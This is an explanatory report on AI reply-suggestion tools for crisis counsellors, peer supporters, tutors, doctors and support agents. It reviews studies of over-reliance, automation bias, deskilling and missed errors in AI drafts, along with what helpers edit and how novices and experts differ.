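# AI-Suggested Replies and the Skills of Human Helpers: Over-Reliance, Deskilling and Training Design

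## What reply-suggestion tools do, and what over-reliance and deskilling mean

Reply-suggestion tools are AI systems that propose wording to a person answering a request for help. Crisis counsellors, volunteers on peer-support sites, tutors, doctors and customer-support staff now use them, mostly in text chat. In this report, the helper is the person who replies, whether a paid professional or a trained volunteer, and the client is the person who asked for help, such as a patient, student or customer. A suggested reply is any wording the system proposes for the helper's next message.

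Organisations want such tools because good helpers are scarce and training them is slow. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for online mathematics tutors that costs about $20 per tutor a year, and cites an estimate of at least $4,800 a year per teacher for a conventional coaching programme. These costs may not be comparable, because a coach tries to make a lasting improvement in the teacher's skill. Software that suggests good sentences during a session might do that too, or it might improve the session but leave the tutor no more skilled than before, perhaps less. A more immediate danger is that a helper sends a suggestion they should have rejected.

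### One message, several kinds of help

Suppose a client on a peer-support site writes, "My job is becoming more and more stressful with each passing day." Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), who built HAILEY, a tool for volunteers on such sites, use this message as an example in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*. The HAILEY suggestions below are theirs, but the wording for the other kinds of tool is invented.

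A tool that writes full drafts reads the conversation and returns a complete message, such as "That sounds exhausting, especially if it has been building for a while. What has changed at work?" The helper's remaining work is to judge the draft and then send, edit or discard it. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied a WhatsApp crisis line in India where counsellors can request a draft like this at any point in a chat.

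Tutor CoPilot also returns finished messages, but three at a time. When the tutor presses a button, the software collects up to ten recent chat messages (with names removed), the lesson topic and a teaching strategy. The three replies it suggests follow different strategies. The tutor can edit one, ask for another version, or pick from a longer list that includes a worked example, a similar problem and a simpler question. So the tutor has to compare the replies, and the choice may depend on things about the student that are not in those messages.

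HAILEY needs a draft from the helper before it can suggest edits. For example, a helper writes "Don't worry! I'm there for you." and asks for help. The software reads the draft together with the client's post, then proposes replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. The helper can accept each edit with a click, change it, or borrow the idea and write something else. The helper writes the first draft unaided, but it is mostly the software that identifies what was wrong with it.

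Other tools suggest a strategy, which for the stressed client might be "reflect the feeling" or "ask an open question". The helper has to know what that means and turn it into a sentence. The first version of CARE, a training tool that Hsu, Shah and colleagues (2023) present in *Helping the Helper*, works partly this way. One component predicts which techniques fit the conversation, drawing on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people work through mixed feelings about a change. Another component writes up to three example replies that use those techniques. A trainee can use the technique label and ignore the wording, or use the wording and ignore the label. Hsu and colleagues confined the tool to practice sessions.

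A hint gives the helper even less. For the same conversation, the tool might return only "You don't yet know how long this has been going on", leaving the helper to choose both the technique and the words. The term causes some confusion in tutoring because Tutor CoPilot's "Provide a hint" strategy gives the tutor a finished message containing a hint for the student. Hints, named strategies and HAILEY's edits are all partial suggestions, which leave the helper to write the rest of the message.

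Some tools give feedback only after the helper has sent the reply. In the later version of CARE, which Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, a trainee chats with a language model that plays the client, and can open comments on each reply already sent. The comments point out strengths. Where the software detects a fault, they also include what the reply should have aimed at, an explanation of what would have served that aim better, and an alternative wording. For example, a comment on "Don't worry!" might be that the reassurance closed the subject before the client had described it. The trainee writes each reply alone, and the comment comes too late to improve it, which matters little with a simulated client but a good deal with a real one.

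### What suggestion-only mode guarantees

The Indian crisis line and Tutor CoPilot both run in suggestion-only mode, in which the software can propose wording but only the human can send it. This means that a person responsible for the client sees every message first and can stop a harmful one or add information the software did not have.

Requiring helpers to approve each suggested reply does not ensure that they consider what they would have said themselves. A counsellor who reads forty acceptable drafts in a shift and sends them all unchanged has practised reading and approving replies, but not writing them. Pham and colleagues raise a related concern that their own system may favour efficiency over counsellors' engagement by asking them to accept or edit whole drafts.

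A tool's design does not by itself determine how much of the thinking its user does. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the kind of assistance a system offers from the share of the thinking that the person does, and breaks that thinking into parts such as planning, generating, checking and correcting. A passive helper can follow a hint without question, while a careful one can analyse a full draft and learn from it. Partial suggestions make it harder to avoid composing altogether, but little more can be concluded from the interface alone.

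### Over-reliance, deskilling and failure to form skill

Over-reliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong, or worse than what the helper would have written. For example, an experienced counsellor busy with three chats might send a draft recommending breathing exercises, which the counsellor would never have suggested unaided, to a client who said ten minutes earlier that they bring on panic. Such mistakes come from automation bias, the habit of following automated recommendations without enough checking. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a framework for medical diagnosis, notes that this bias takes two forms. In one, bad advice displaces a sound judgement, as with the breathing exercises. In the other, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert. In a crisis chat, for instance, a helper might fail to ask about suicide because the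 draft left the question out.

Deskilling is a decline in an unaided skill that a person once had. A counsellor who used to find the right opening for a difficult chat might, after a year of using AI drafts, struggle to write one when the system is down. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper on medical training, describes deskilling as regression through disuse.

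Novices may fail to form a skill in the first place. A volunteer who has the tool from the first shift may never learn to put a client's feeling into words, because the drafts always did it. One counsellor interviewed by Pham and colleagues feared something like this, and expected to lack skills of their own when they moved from chat to phone calls. Tsim and colleagues call the problem "never-skilling", as does Greengrass. A review of the medical literature, *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, uses "upskilling inhibition" for the loss of chances to acquire a skill, and distinguishes it from the erosion of existing expertise.

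A helper can suffer any of these without the others. The counsellor with three chats may make one bad decision and lose no skill. Another may catch every faulty draft and still lose skill, because the good drafts leave nothing to write. A novice cannot lose an ability they never had. The distinction matters in practice because a more accurate tool reduces the opportunities for over-reliance but gives the helper even less reason to write their own replies. If the tool's drafts were always at least as good as the helper's own, over-reliance would be impossible by definition.

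Greengrass, as well as Tsim and colleagues, adds another possibility, "mis-skilling", in which the learner acquires a skill but learns it wrongly. Some counsellors on the Indian line complained that the drafts moved to coping techniques too early. A novice who picked up that habit from the tool would be a worse counsellor for it. Neither paper measures how often mis-skilling happens.

### Performance and learning

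Fan's notation keeps these outcomes apart. Let Y be the quality of the message the helper sends with assistance. Let K0 be the helper's unaided skill before a period of using the tool, and K1 the unaided skill afterwards. The change in skill is then

K1 − K0

and Y does not appear in it. Fan asks that K cover retention over time and transfer to new problems, which for a helper means a different client and preferably a gap of some weeks.

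Take some invented figures, in which a supervisor scores replies from 0 to 100 over six months:

| | K0 | Y, first week | Y, sixth month | K1 | K1 − K0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced counsellor, with tool | 70 | 78 | 84 | 64 | −6 |
| New volunteer, with tool | 45 | 70 | 78 | 46 | +1 |
| New volunteer, no tool | 45 | – | – | 60 | +15 |

The counsellor's assisted messages have improved by six points, while the counsellor's own ability has dropped by six. A manager who reviews only what clients receive would see steady progress. The volunteer with the tool has not declined, so a before-and-after test would not reveal a problem. The loss is visible only in comparison with the volunteer who worked without the tool and gained fourteen points more. Detecting deskilling therefore requires a baseline, and detecting a failure to form skill requires a comparison group as well. The table does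 not show over-reliance, since an average Y of 84 can easily include a few messages in which a poor draft replaced a good reply.

Whether a six-point drop is large depends on how widely helpers' scores vary, so researchers usually report an effect size, d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If counsellors' scores have a standard deviation of 12, a drop of six points is d = −0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In a study of 94 novice counsellors, Louie and colleagues found that those who practised on simulated clients and received feedback scored higher on empathy than those who practised without feedback (d = 0.72). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the feedback group scored higher than roughly 76 per cent of the other group. The effect size doesn't measure whether a client would notice the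 difference.

Psychologists have long distinguished performance from learning. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning versus performance*, reviewed decades of research and concluded that performance during training is often an unreliable guide to lasting change. Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, describe a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan that shows this clearly. Participants learned three movement patterns, each of which involved knocking down three of six small barriers in a set order. They made 18 attempts at each pattern, with some practising one pattern at a time and others practising the patterns in random order. Those who practised one pattern at a time improved faster. But on a random-order test ten days later, they seemed to have learned almost nothing, while those who had practised in random order did far better.

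### Why effort may be what builds the skill

Robert Bjork calls conditions like random-order practice "desirable difficulties" because they slow a learner down during training but make the learning last longer. Other examples are spreading practice over time and testing oneself instead of rereading. The example closest to writing messages is producing an answer instead of being shown it, which has a long-term benefit called the generation effect. Bjork and Bjork argue that someone who looks up an answer they could have worked out misses a powerful chance to learn.

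They explain this with two quantities. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can access a piece of knowledge or a skill at a given moment, and cues in the surroundings raise it. Storage strength is how well that knowledge or skill is connected to everything else the person knows, and it slows forgetting. Current performance reflects only retrieval strength, and practising something that is already fully accessible adds little storage strength. A helper who answers the stressed client alone has to recall what the client said earlier, choose between a question and a reflection, and notice that the first attempt sounds flat. A full draft on the screen makes a decent reply as accessible as it could be, so if the theory applies to suggested replies, approving the draft should teach the helper very little.

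These findings about practice may not carry over to helping conversations. Shea and Morgan's participants were learning arm movements. In another study that Bjork and Bjork cite, people learned formulas for the volumes of solids. A week later, those who had practised the formulas mixed together solved 63 per cent of new problems, against 20 per cent for those who had practised them one at a time. Both tasks have right answers, whereas a reply to a distressed person does not, and much of the skill lies in seeing how the client takes it. Fan, who reviews experiments with AI (mostly on students and other learners), regards the idea that outcomes depend on who does the thinking as a strong candidate, but not yet established. The trials assigned people to different interfaces, but none assigned them to think more or less.

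In *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, Bjork (2016) adds that difficulty is desirable only if the learner is equipped to succeed at producing the answer. A volunteer who has never heard of reflective listening gains little from having to write a reply without a suggestion. Some work also teaches nothing. Greengrass separates the effort that builds a clinician's reasoning from the burden of duplicated information and bad interfaces, which a tool can remove without weakening skill. He warns, however, that sorting information and deciding what to attend to are easy to mistake for that kind of burden, and that clinicians need to stay able to do both.

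Teachers have long used scaffolding, temporary support that lets a learner do a task that is still too hard to do alone. Tsim and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was interested in what a learner can do with a more knowledgeable person's help but not yet alone. Fading means gradually reducing that support as the learner improves. A new volunteer might start by comparing full drafts, then see only strategy names, and finally work without suggestions.

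Tsim and colleagues think a clinician needs both a path on which AI support fades and one on which it stays for good and the learner becomes more deliberate in using it. Even helpers who usually have the tool need unaided skill, for example to handle phone calls and outages and to recognise a bad draft. But how far support should fade depends partly on whether the tool will always be there. A counsellor who will soon be answering calls needs to learn to work without suggestions, whereas a customer-support agent who will always work in chat might reasonably keep a tool that shows only strategy names, provided they can still tell when a suggestion is wrong.

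## How helpers use suggested replies, and which errors they let through

Helpers are more likely to notice a bad suggestion if they already have some idea of what they would say. Whether they have one depends partly on when the suggestion arrives and how busy they are. Helpers who notice a bad suggestion still have to change it, which takes more work than sending it.

### From request to sending

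Counsellors on the Indian crisis line that Pham and colleagues studied ask for a draft, which appears in a separate panel. Doctors often get one without asking. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes hospital inboxes that show a draft underneath the patient's message. The doctor can start from the draft or from a blank reply.

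Counsellors tend to ask for a draft when they are struggling. Of the 20 counsellors whom Pham and colleagues interviewed, 18 spoke of turning to the tool when stuck, 17 when overloaded and 12 when short of time. Counsellors have the least attention to spare for checking at those moments, so asking for a draft may not be safer, even though a counsellor who asks has at least read the chat and decided that they want help.

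The helper then reads the draft. If they haven't yet decided what to say, a plausible draft can pull their judgement towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. They may check only that it sounds right. Even a careful reader has to remember information the software didn't have, such as what the client said last week or how a patient looked at the last appointment.

The helper then sends, edits or discards the draft, and sending is nearly always the least work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a data-labelling task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. Labelling data isn't much like consoling someone, but in chat too, rewriting a suggestion takes more effort than clicking to send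 it.

A helper who edits a suggested reply hasn't necessarily checked its advice either. They may soften the greeting and shorten a sentence but leave bad advice in place, and the system will still log the message as edited.

### What counsellors changed on the Indian crisis line

The crisis line introduced its drafting tool on 8 March 2025. Over the next seven months, 108 counsellors sent 94,209 messages while using it, and Pham and colleagues analysed the 27,778 that counsellors had substantially edited. They identified these by comparing each suggestion with the sent message using BLEU, a score of how much wording two texts share. They left out pairs that scored above 0.9, where the counsellor had typically changed only some punctuation or a word or two, and messages where the counsellor had rejected the suggestion.

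The messages left out, 70.5 per cent of the total, must include rejected suggestions as well as those sent nearly unchanged, because the 27,778 messages kept are 29.5 per cent of the 94,209. The paper prints the 70.5 per cent next to its description of the nearly unchanged messages, but it is not an acceptance rate, and the paper gives no separate count of rejections. Counsellors sent about 60 per cent of suggestions nearly unchanged if they rejected one in ten, but about 30 per cent if they rejected four in ten. Neither figure would establish over-reliance, because nobody judged whether the unchanged drafts were good.

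A language model sorted the counsellors' edits into types, and the researchers checked a random sample of its labels. A message could have several types of edit. The most common was deleting a question, which happened in 55.0 per cent of the edited messages. Counsellors reworded a question in 25.7 per cent. They removed expressions of empathy in 33.5 per cent and added them in only 7.5 per cent. They made the message more specific to the client in 16.5 per cent, and vaguer in only 15 messages.

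Nearly every draft shown in Pham and colleagues' paper ends with a question. In one example, the draft sympathises with a client who feels blamed all the time, offers to listen, and then asks what they would like to talk about next. The counsellor cut the question. The researchers observed that some counsellors often removed or softened questions early in a chat to build rapport and let the client lead. Others liked the questions. A single question is reasonable, but a client who is asked one after every message may feel interviewed.

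Counsellors often deleted empathetic wording, which is surprising because it was the benefit they mentioned most in their open survey answers. Repetition may explain this. Almost a quarter of those surveyed complained of repetitive drafts, and a sympathetic opening that helps a rushed counsellor at the start of a chat could become irritating by the fifth message.

Helpers most clearly added what the software lacked when they made messages more specific. One counsellor added that there seemed to be a network problem, which the draft didn't mention. Drafts can cause omissions, but they also sometimes included things the counsellor had missed. One interviewee said a draft had mentioned the absence of a client's husband, which changed how the counsellor saw the whole case.

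Edits show only the faults that counsellors noticed. No one checked the sent messages for overlooked risk, and missing a risk matters most when a client is suicidal. Of those surveyed, 19.6 per cent said the tool helped most in suicide and self-harm cases, while 14.3 per cent said it helped least in them.

### Feeling more skilled, and fearing the opposite

In the survey, 69.6 per cent of counsellors agreed that the tool had enhanced their counselling skills, while 55 per cent of interviewees raised the fear that skills would waste away. Both figures can be true because they come from different people answering different questions. The survey went only to counsellors who had used the tool for at least a month, and 56 of the 69 replied. This left out anyone who had avoided the tool to protect their own learning. For the interviews, Pham and colleagues deliberately chose a range of people,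 including some who had never used it. Interviewees also had up to an hour to bring up worries, which the survey's tick-box statement about enhanced skills did not allow.

Seventeen of the 20 interviewees described some gain in skill and 11 described a fear of losing it, so at least eight described both.

The survey answers also varied with experience:

| Counselling experience | Respondents | Agreed that the tool enhanced their skills | Mean score (1 to 5) | Agreed that it helped keep clients safe |
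|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 20 | 75.0% | 3.90 | 45.0% |
| 6 to 12 months | 13 | 76.9% | 3.77 | 84.6% |
| 1 to 3 years | 16 | 62.5% | 3.75 | 75.0% |
| Over 3 years | 7 | 57.1% | 3.57 | 85.7% |

Newer counsellors were slightly more likely to feel that they were learning. In the bottom row, four of the seven people agreed, and one more would have raised the figure to 71 per cent. The trend could mean that beginners have more to learn from a decent draft, or that they are worse at telling whether they have learned anything.

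The newest counsellors were the least convinced that the tool helped with safety. One, who handles a single client at a time, told the interviewers that in a high-risk case they could write a better reply in the time the tool took to respond. A counsellor with over three years' experience, who often has three chats open, valued the tool's reminders to make extra safety checks. The difference may be due as much to workload as to experience.

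Nobody measured the counsellors' unaided skill before or after the tool's launch. The survey went out in April and May 2025, within three months of the launch, which is early to notice a decline. Pham and colleagues warn that self-reports can diverge from measured performance. Their study is good evidence that counsellors like the tool and worry about it, but it can't show whether the counsellors' skill rose or fell.

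### The HAILEY trial

The best-known experiment on suggestions in peer support predates ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues recruited 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online peer-support platform, between April and September 2021 and published the results in a journal in 2023. They tested HAILEY, which suggests edits to a draft that the volunteer has already begun.

After a short lesson on empathy, each volunteer wrote replies to ten old posts from the platform. HAILEY was available to 139 volunteers and not to the other 161. The researchers had filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm, and no real client received the replies.

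In the main result, replies written with HAILEY scored 19.6 per cent higher for empathy than the other group's. A software classifier scored the replies from 0 to 6, and the averages were 1.77 and 1.48. Other TalkLife users also compared the replies. They preferred the HAILEY group's reply 46.9 per cent of the time and the other group's 37.4 per cent, and rated the two equal the rest of the time. These users had not written the original posts, so neither measure shows how a client in distress would have taken the reply.

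Weaker helpers gained more. Among the 95 volunteers who had never done peer support online, the classifier measured a 33.7 per cent gain, against 12.5 per cent for those with some experience. Among the 91 who said they found the replies hard to write, the gain was 38.9 per cent, against 11.9 per cent for the rest. Without HAILEY, this group scored well below everyone else (1.25 against 1.60), but with it they scored almost as high (1.74 against 1.79). Researchers have looked for the same pattern among tutors and customer-support agents.

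These subgroup results need some caution because Sharma and colleagues ran the comparisons after the fact. They also asked about difficulty at the end of the session, when HAILEY might already have changed who found the task hard. The result for experience is more reliable because the volunteers reported their experience before they started.

### Were HAILEY's users over-reliant?

Sharma and colleagues cite how often volunteers used the AI as evidence that they did not become overly reliant on it. Of the 116 volunteers whose habits they could classify, 22.4 per cent never asked for suggestions, 6.0 per cent asked once, 56.0 per cent asked often and 15.5 per cent asked for every post. Only three people asked every time and always used the suggestions. When the researchers looked at how people used the suggestions, about 65 per cent mostly clicked them straight into the reply, 18 per cent took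 the idea and reworded it, and 17 per cent ignored them.

How often someone uses a tool is a poor measure of over-reliance, because a volunteer can accept ten good edits without over-relying, or over-rely by accepting just two tactless ones. To measure over-reliance, the trial would have needed to include some suggestions known to be bad. Volunteers flagged 2.9 per cent of HAILEY's feedback as inappropriate or unsafe, including one suggestion that read "It's a bad face", but how many poor suggestions they accepted is unknown.

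The session was also short, averaging 20.6 minutes including the lesson and two surveys. A habit of relying on suggestions would probably take longer to develop. Participants did not have to write without HAILEY afterwards, so the trial did not measure learning. About 70 per cent of them said they felt more confident at giving support, which might reflect learning or just a pleasant experience with a helpful tool.

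The volunteers who never asked for suggestions scored lowest, at 1.13. They scored below even the group that never had HAILEY (1.48), so they were probably different to begin with, perhaps less interested in the task. Their low score is therefore not good evidence that they would have done better with HAILEY.

### Doctors who missed errors in drafts

To find out which errors doctors let through, Biro and colleagues used drafts with known errors in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI drafts answering simulated patient messages, and could edit each one before "sending" it.

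Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes serious errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four faulty AI drafts and, on average, missed two-thirds of them. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35 and 45 per cent sent the faulty drafts without any edits.

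That last figure is lower than the share who missed the errors. If at least 13 doctors missed each error and at most nine sent the draft untouched, at least four edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those doctors as careful.

Nineteen of the 20 doctors found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 15 thought them safe to use. The researchers suspect that the sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant, since people grow more complacent about automation as it becomes more reliable. This is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because the proportion of bad drafts didn't vary. All the doctors worked from drafts, so we also don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing alone. Still, the doctors' review was a weak safeguard, since it stopped about a third of serious errors.

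### How a draft changes the advice

A draft can alter a reply even when it contains no outright mistake. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, studied six radiation oncologists in Boston. Each doctor first answered, without help, 26 invented messages from cancer patients. They then edited drafts by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, until they would have been willing to send them.

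The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two other doctors recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained. On this measure, the edited replies were much closer to the drafts than to what the same doctors had written unaided. The doctors' agreement with one another on clinical content also rose, from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

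Some of this is probably an improvement. A 34-word reply leaves out much that a patient might want to know, and the drafts offered more explanation, self-care advice and guidance on what to do if things got worse. But the drafts were less likely than the doctors to tell a patient to come in, urgently or not. Chen and colleagues suspect that doctors were adopting the model's assessment of the case, when they were supposed to be using the model to express their own.

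The doctors judged that a draft, if sent unedited, risked severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1 per cent) and death in one, usually because it was wrong about how urgent the problem was. These figures include only the dangers the doctors noticed, so the true number may be higher. The study was small, and every doctor wrote unaided first and edited second, so the order of the tasks could explain some of the change. Even so, the increase in length and the shift towards the drafts' content are large for six specialists working in their own field.

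### Drafts in real clinics

In live systems, doctors and nurses ignore most drafts. In the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians typically used between 12 and 20 per cent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York for most of a year and found that they used 19.4 per cent. The rate was much higher at one hospital outside the English-speaking world, where clinicians started from the draft for 58 per cent of messages, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that when clinicians do use a draft, they nearly always edit it before sending.

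These figures are evidence against the idea that doctors will send whatever they are given. Doctors in the Biro experiment had to review a draft for every message, whereas in a clinic they can skip poor drafts and write their own replies. Drafts that look good enough to use are more worrying.

The drafts have not clearly saved time either. At the hospital with the 58 per cent rate, clinicians who kept much of a draft spent less time writing but more time reading before they acted, so the total was about the same. In one of the trials in Hu and colleagues' review, doctors with drafts also read for longer, replied no faster and sent longer messages. Some of that extra reading is presumably checking, so a manager who expects drafts to speed up replies may be expecting doctors to check less.

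*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared the drafts that Stanford clinicians used with those they discarded. In a sample of 1,570 messages, clinicians had used 132 drafts. An automated checker found an average of 0.27 errors in each used draft and 0.69 in each discarded one. Clinicians were especially good at avoiding drafts that failed to answer the patient's question, lacked empathy or contained another patient's details.

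The drafts clinicians used were slightly more likely to contain a few errors, such as failing to refer the patient for more urgent care or leaving out advice on when to seek help. This fits the researchers' expectation that obvious flaws would put clinicians off while subtler clinical ones slipped through, but the evidence is thin. The largest of these differences was 1.1 percentage points, which is one or two messages among 132 drafts. The checker's labels exactly matched a doctor's in only half of a test set of 100. It also examined only the drafts, so clinicians may have fixed the errors before sending their replies.

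### Why missing content is hard to catch

Omissions are harder to notice than visible errors such as a misspelled medicine, because the doctor has to think of a missing warning unprompted. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, makes this point. It also cites a case in which human review cut the share of dictated notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A doctor checking a note can compare it with an appointment they remember, but they can compare a suggested reply only with the reply they would have written.

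The Biro experiment gives only mixed support to the idea that omissions are especially hard to notice. Fifteen of the 20 doctors failed to flag the ketoacidosis, an omission, but at least 13 also missed the misspelled medicine, which was in plain view. Many of the misses may be due to inattention in general.

AI drafts often leave out questions that the helper needs to ask. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same patients. The models were particularly poor at asking for more information, such as where the pain was or whether the patient was taking a prescribed drug. Counsellors on the Indian crisis line mostly cut questions from drafts, whereas a doctor has to notice when a question is missing. A draft without the question can seem complete even though nobody yet understands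 the patient's problem.

Three small models that a hospital could run itself, used without special adaptation, produced drafts that covered about a quarter of what the clinicians had written. Only 7 per cent of the drafts' content matched anything in the clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the university's account of the research, concludes that doctors may spend longer editing such drafts than writing replies themselves. But the researchers estimated the editing from differences between texts and did not time any doctors. The Boston oncologists barely agreed with each other when they wrote unaided, so a draft that differs from one clinician's reply isn't always at fault.

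### Better drafts and automation bias

Newer models write better drafts. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate replies to 51 cancer patients' messages without knowing where the replies came from. Drafts from the tool built into Epic, a widely used records system, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from systems based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected these drafts to need less editing. Cao and colleagues did not measure safety or actual editing time. Stronger models were available by late 2026.

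Better drafts should contain fewer errors, but helpers may catch a smaller share of them if the complacency that Biro and colleagues suspected is real. Whether patients end up safer depends on which effect is larger. Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 10 per cent of drafts and doctors catch half of them, so 5 per cent of patients receive one. If a better tool errs in 2 per cent of drafts and doctors catch none, only 2 per cent of patients receive one. But doctors who have stopped checking won't catch the extra errors if the tool handles a new kind of case badly.

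Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions, at least in reading X-rays. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

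These figures can't be applied to chat, because most replies, unlike mammograms, have no correct classification. Fluent wording could make the bias worse in text, because a confident sentence may seem better founded than it is. The review calls this worry plausible but found no studies that had tested it directly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, notes that non-specialists and doctors in training may benefit from AI help but also be more prone to accept it uncritically. Nobody appears to have tested this in reply-writing by giving novice and experienced counsellors the same faulty drafts and counting how many each group sends.

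### Whose words are they?

Helpers can feel uneasy about sending a suggested draft even when it has no errors. One counsellor, unsure whether they had been completely authentic with the client, told Pham and colleagues, "They're still not my sentences." Similar worries came up in 18 of the 20 interviews, but only 10.7 per cent of survey respondents mentioned them. Fourteen interviewees said they used the tool less after clients asked whether they were talking to an AI. Among other changes, the researchers suggest offering smaller pieces of text instead of whole drafts.

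Clients ask that question even when there is no AI. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) found that clients suspected AI in 1.5 per cent of 75,777 conversations on the same helpline in which counsellors had no AI assistance. The monthly rate rose from 0.8 per cent in June 2024 to 2.6 per cent in March 2025. Some clients may have been reacting to the automated messages that open many chats, and the researchers can't rule out that a few counsellors were secretly using AI.

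Counsellors on the line guessed that instant replies and perfect grammar made people suspect AI. In the conversations that Shah and colleagues studied, suspicion more often followed unanswered questions, repetitive or impersonal replies, and long delays. A person handling several chats at once can cause all of these problems without software. A good draft might help with some of them, though repetitiveness was also the most common complaint about the drafts.

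About a fifth of the suspicious clients (250 of 1,157) said they wanted a human, and two said they would prefer an AI. Patients may mind AI less. In a survey experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, 1,455 people preferred AI-drafted replies to doctors' own, and were only slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. But they were judging hypothetical medical messages and were not in crisis.

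The counsellor's response seemed to matter. When counsellors reassured the client, 55 per cent of clients became less suspicious and another 28 per cent moved on. When counsellors steered back to the client's problem without answering, about half of clients kept pressing, grew frustrated or left. The counsellors in these chats could honestly write, as one did, "I assure you; this is not ai!" A counsellor who sends edited AI drafts can't truthfully say that no AI is involved, but can still promise that a person is reading the chat and deciding what to send.

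## Whether novices gain more than experts while the tool is on

HAILEY helped inexperienced volunteers most, but it was tested only in a session of about twenty minutes. Studies of paid customer-support agents and tutors, who worked with real people for weeks or months, found a similar pattern. In customer support, the best agents did slightly worse work with suggestions than without them. All of these results are for performance with the tool on (Y in Fan's notation), so they can't show what anyone learned.

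### Gains among the least experienced

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines and used text chat to answer technical questions from small businesses in the United States, on matters such as payroll or lost passwords. The tool, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Its makers trained it on past chats and marked those written by the company's top agents so that it would pick up their habits. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38 per cent of them.

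The company introduced the tool in stages, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because trainers and money were short, so some agents had it months before others on the same team. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's results changed after the agent got the tool with how results changed over the same months among agents who didn't have it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between agents and seasonal effects such as tax time. Managers chose who went first, which could still distort the comparison. But the company had also run a small pilot with randomly chosen agents, and the 22 who received the tool showed similar gains over their colleagues.

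With the tool, agents resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour, or about 2.3 instead of 2.0. They finished each chat sooner and handled more chats at once. The share of issues they resolved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed.

Less skilled and newer agents gained more from the tool than skilled and experienced ones. The researchers ranked agents on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they had the tool, and divided them into fifths. With the tool, the bottom fifth resolved 36 per cent more issues per hour, while the top fifth gained nothing. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour, and those with over a year in the job showed no gain.

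New agents who had the tool from the start were resolving 2.5 issues per hour after two months. Agents who never had it took eight to ten months to get there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this a learning curve, because an agent who merely follows good suggestions can resolve as many issues as one who has learned from them. (They used software outages to look for learning separately.)

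The Tutor CoPilot trial had a stronger design because Wang and colleagues randomly chose which tutors got the tool. For seven weeks in spring 2024, 783 tutors taught mathematics by chat to 1,013 students in a school district in the southern United States. The students were mostly aged about 8 to 12 and had scored below grade level the year before. Each lesson could end with an "exit ticket", a short test that the student takes without the tutor's help. Students passed it in 66 per cent of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62 per cent of sessions with tutors who did not.

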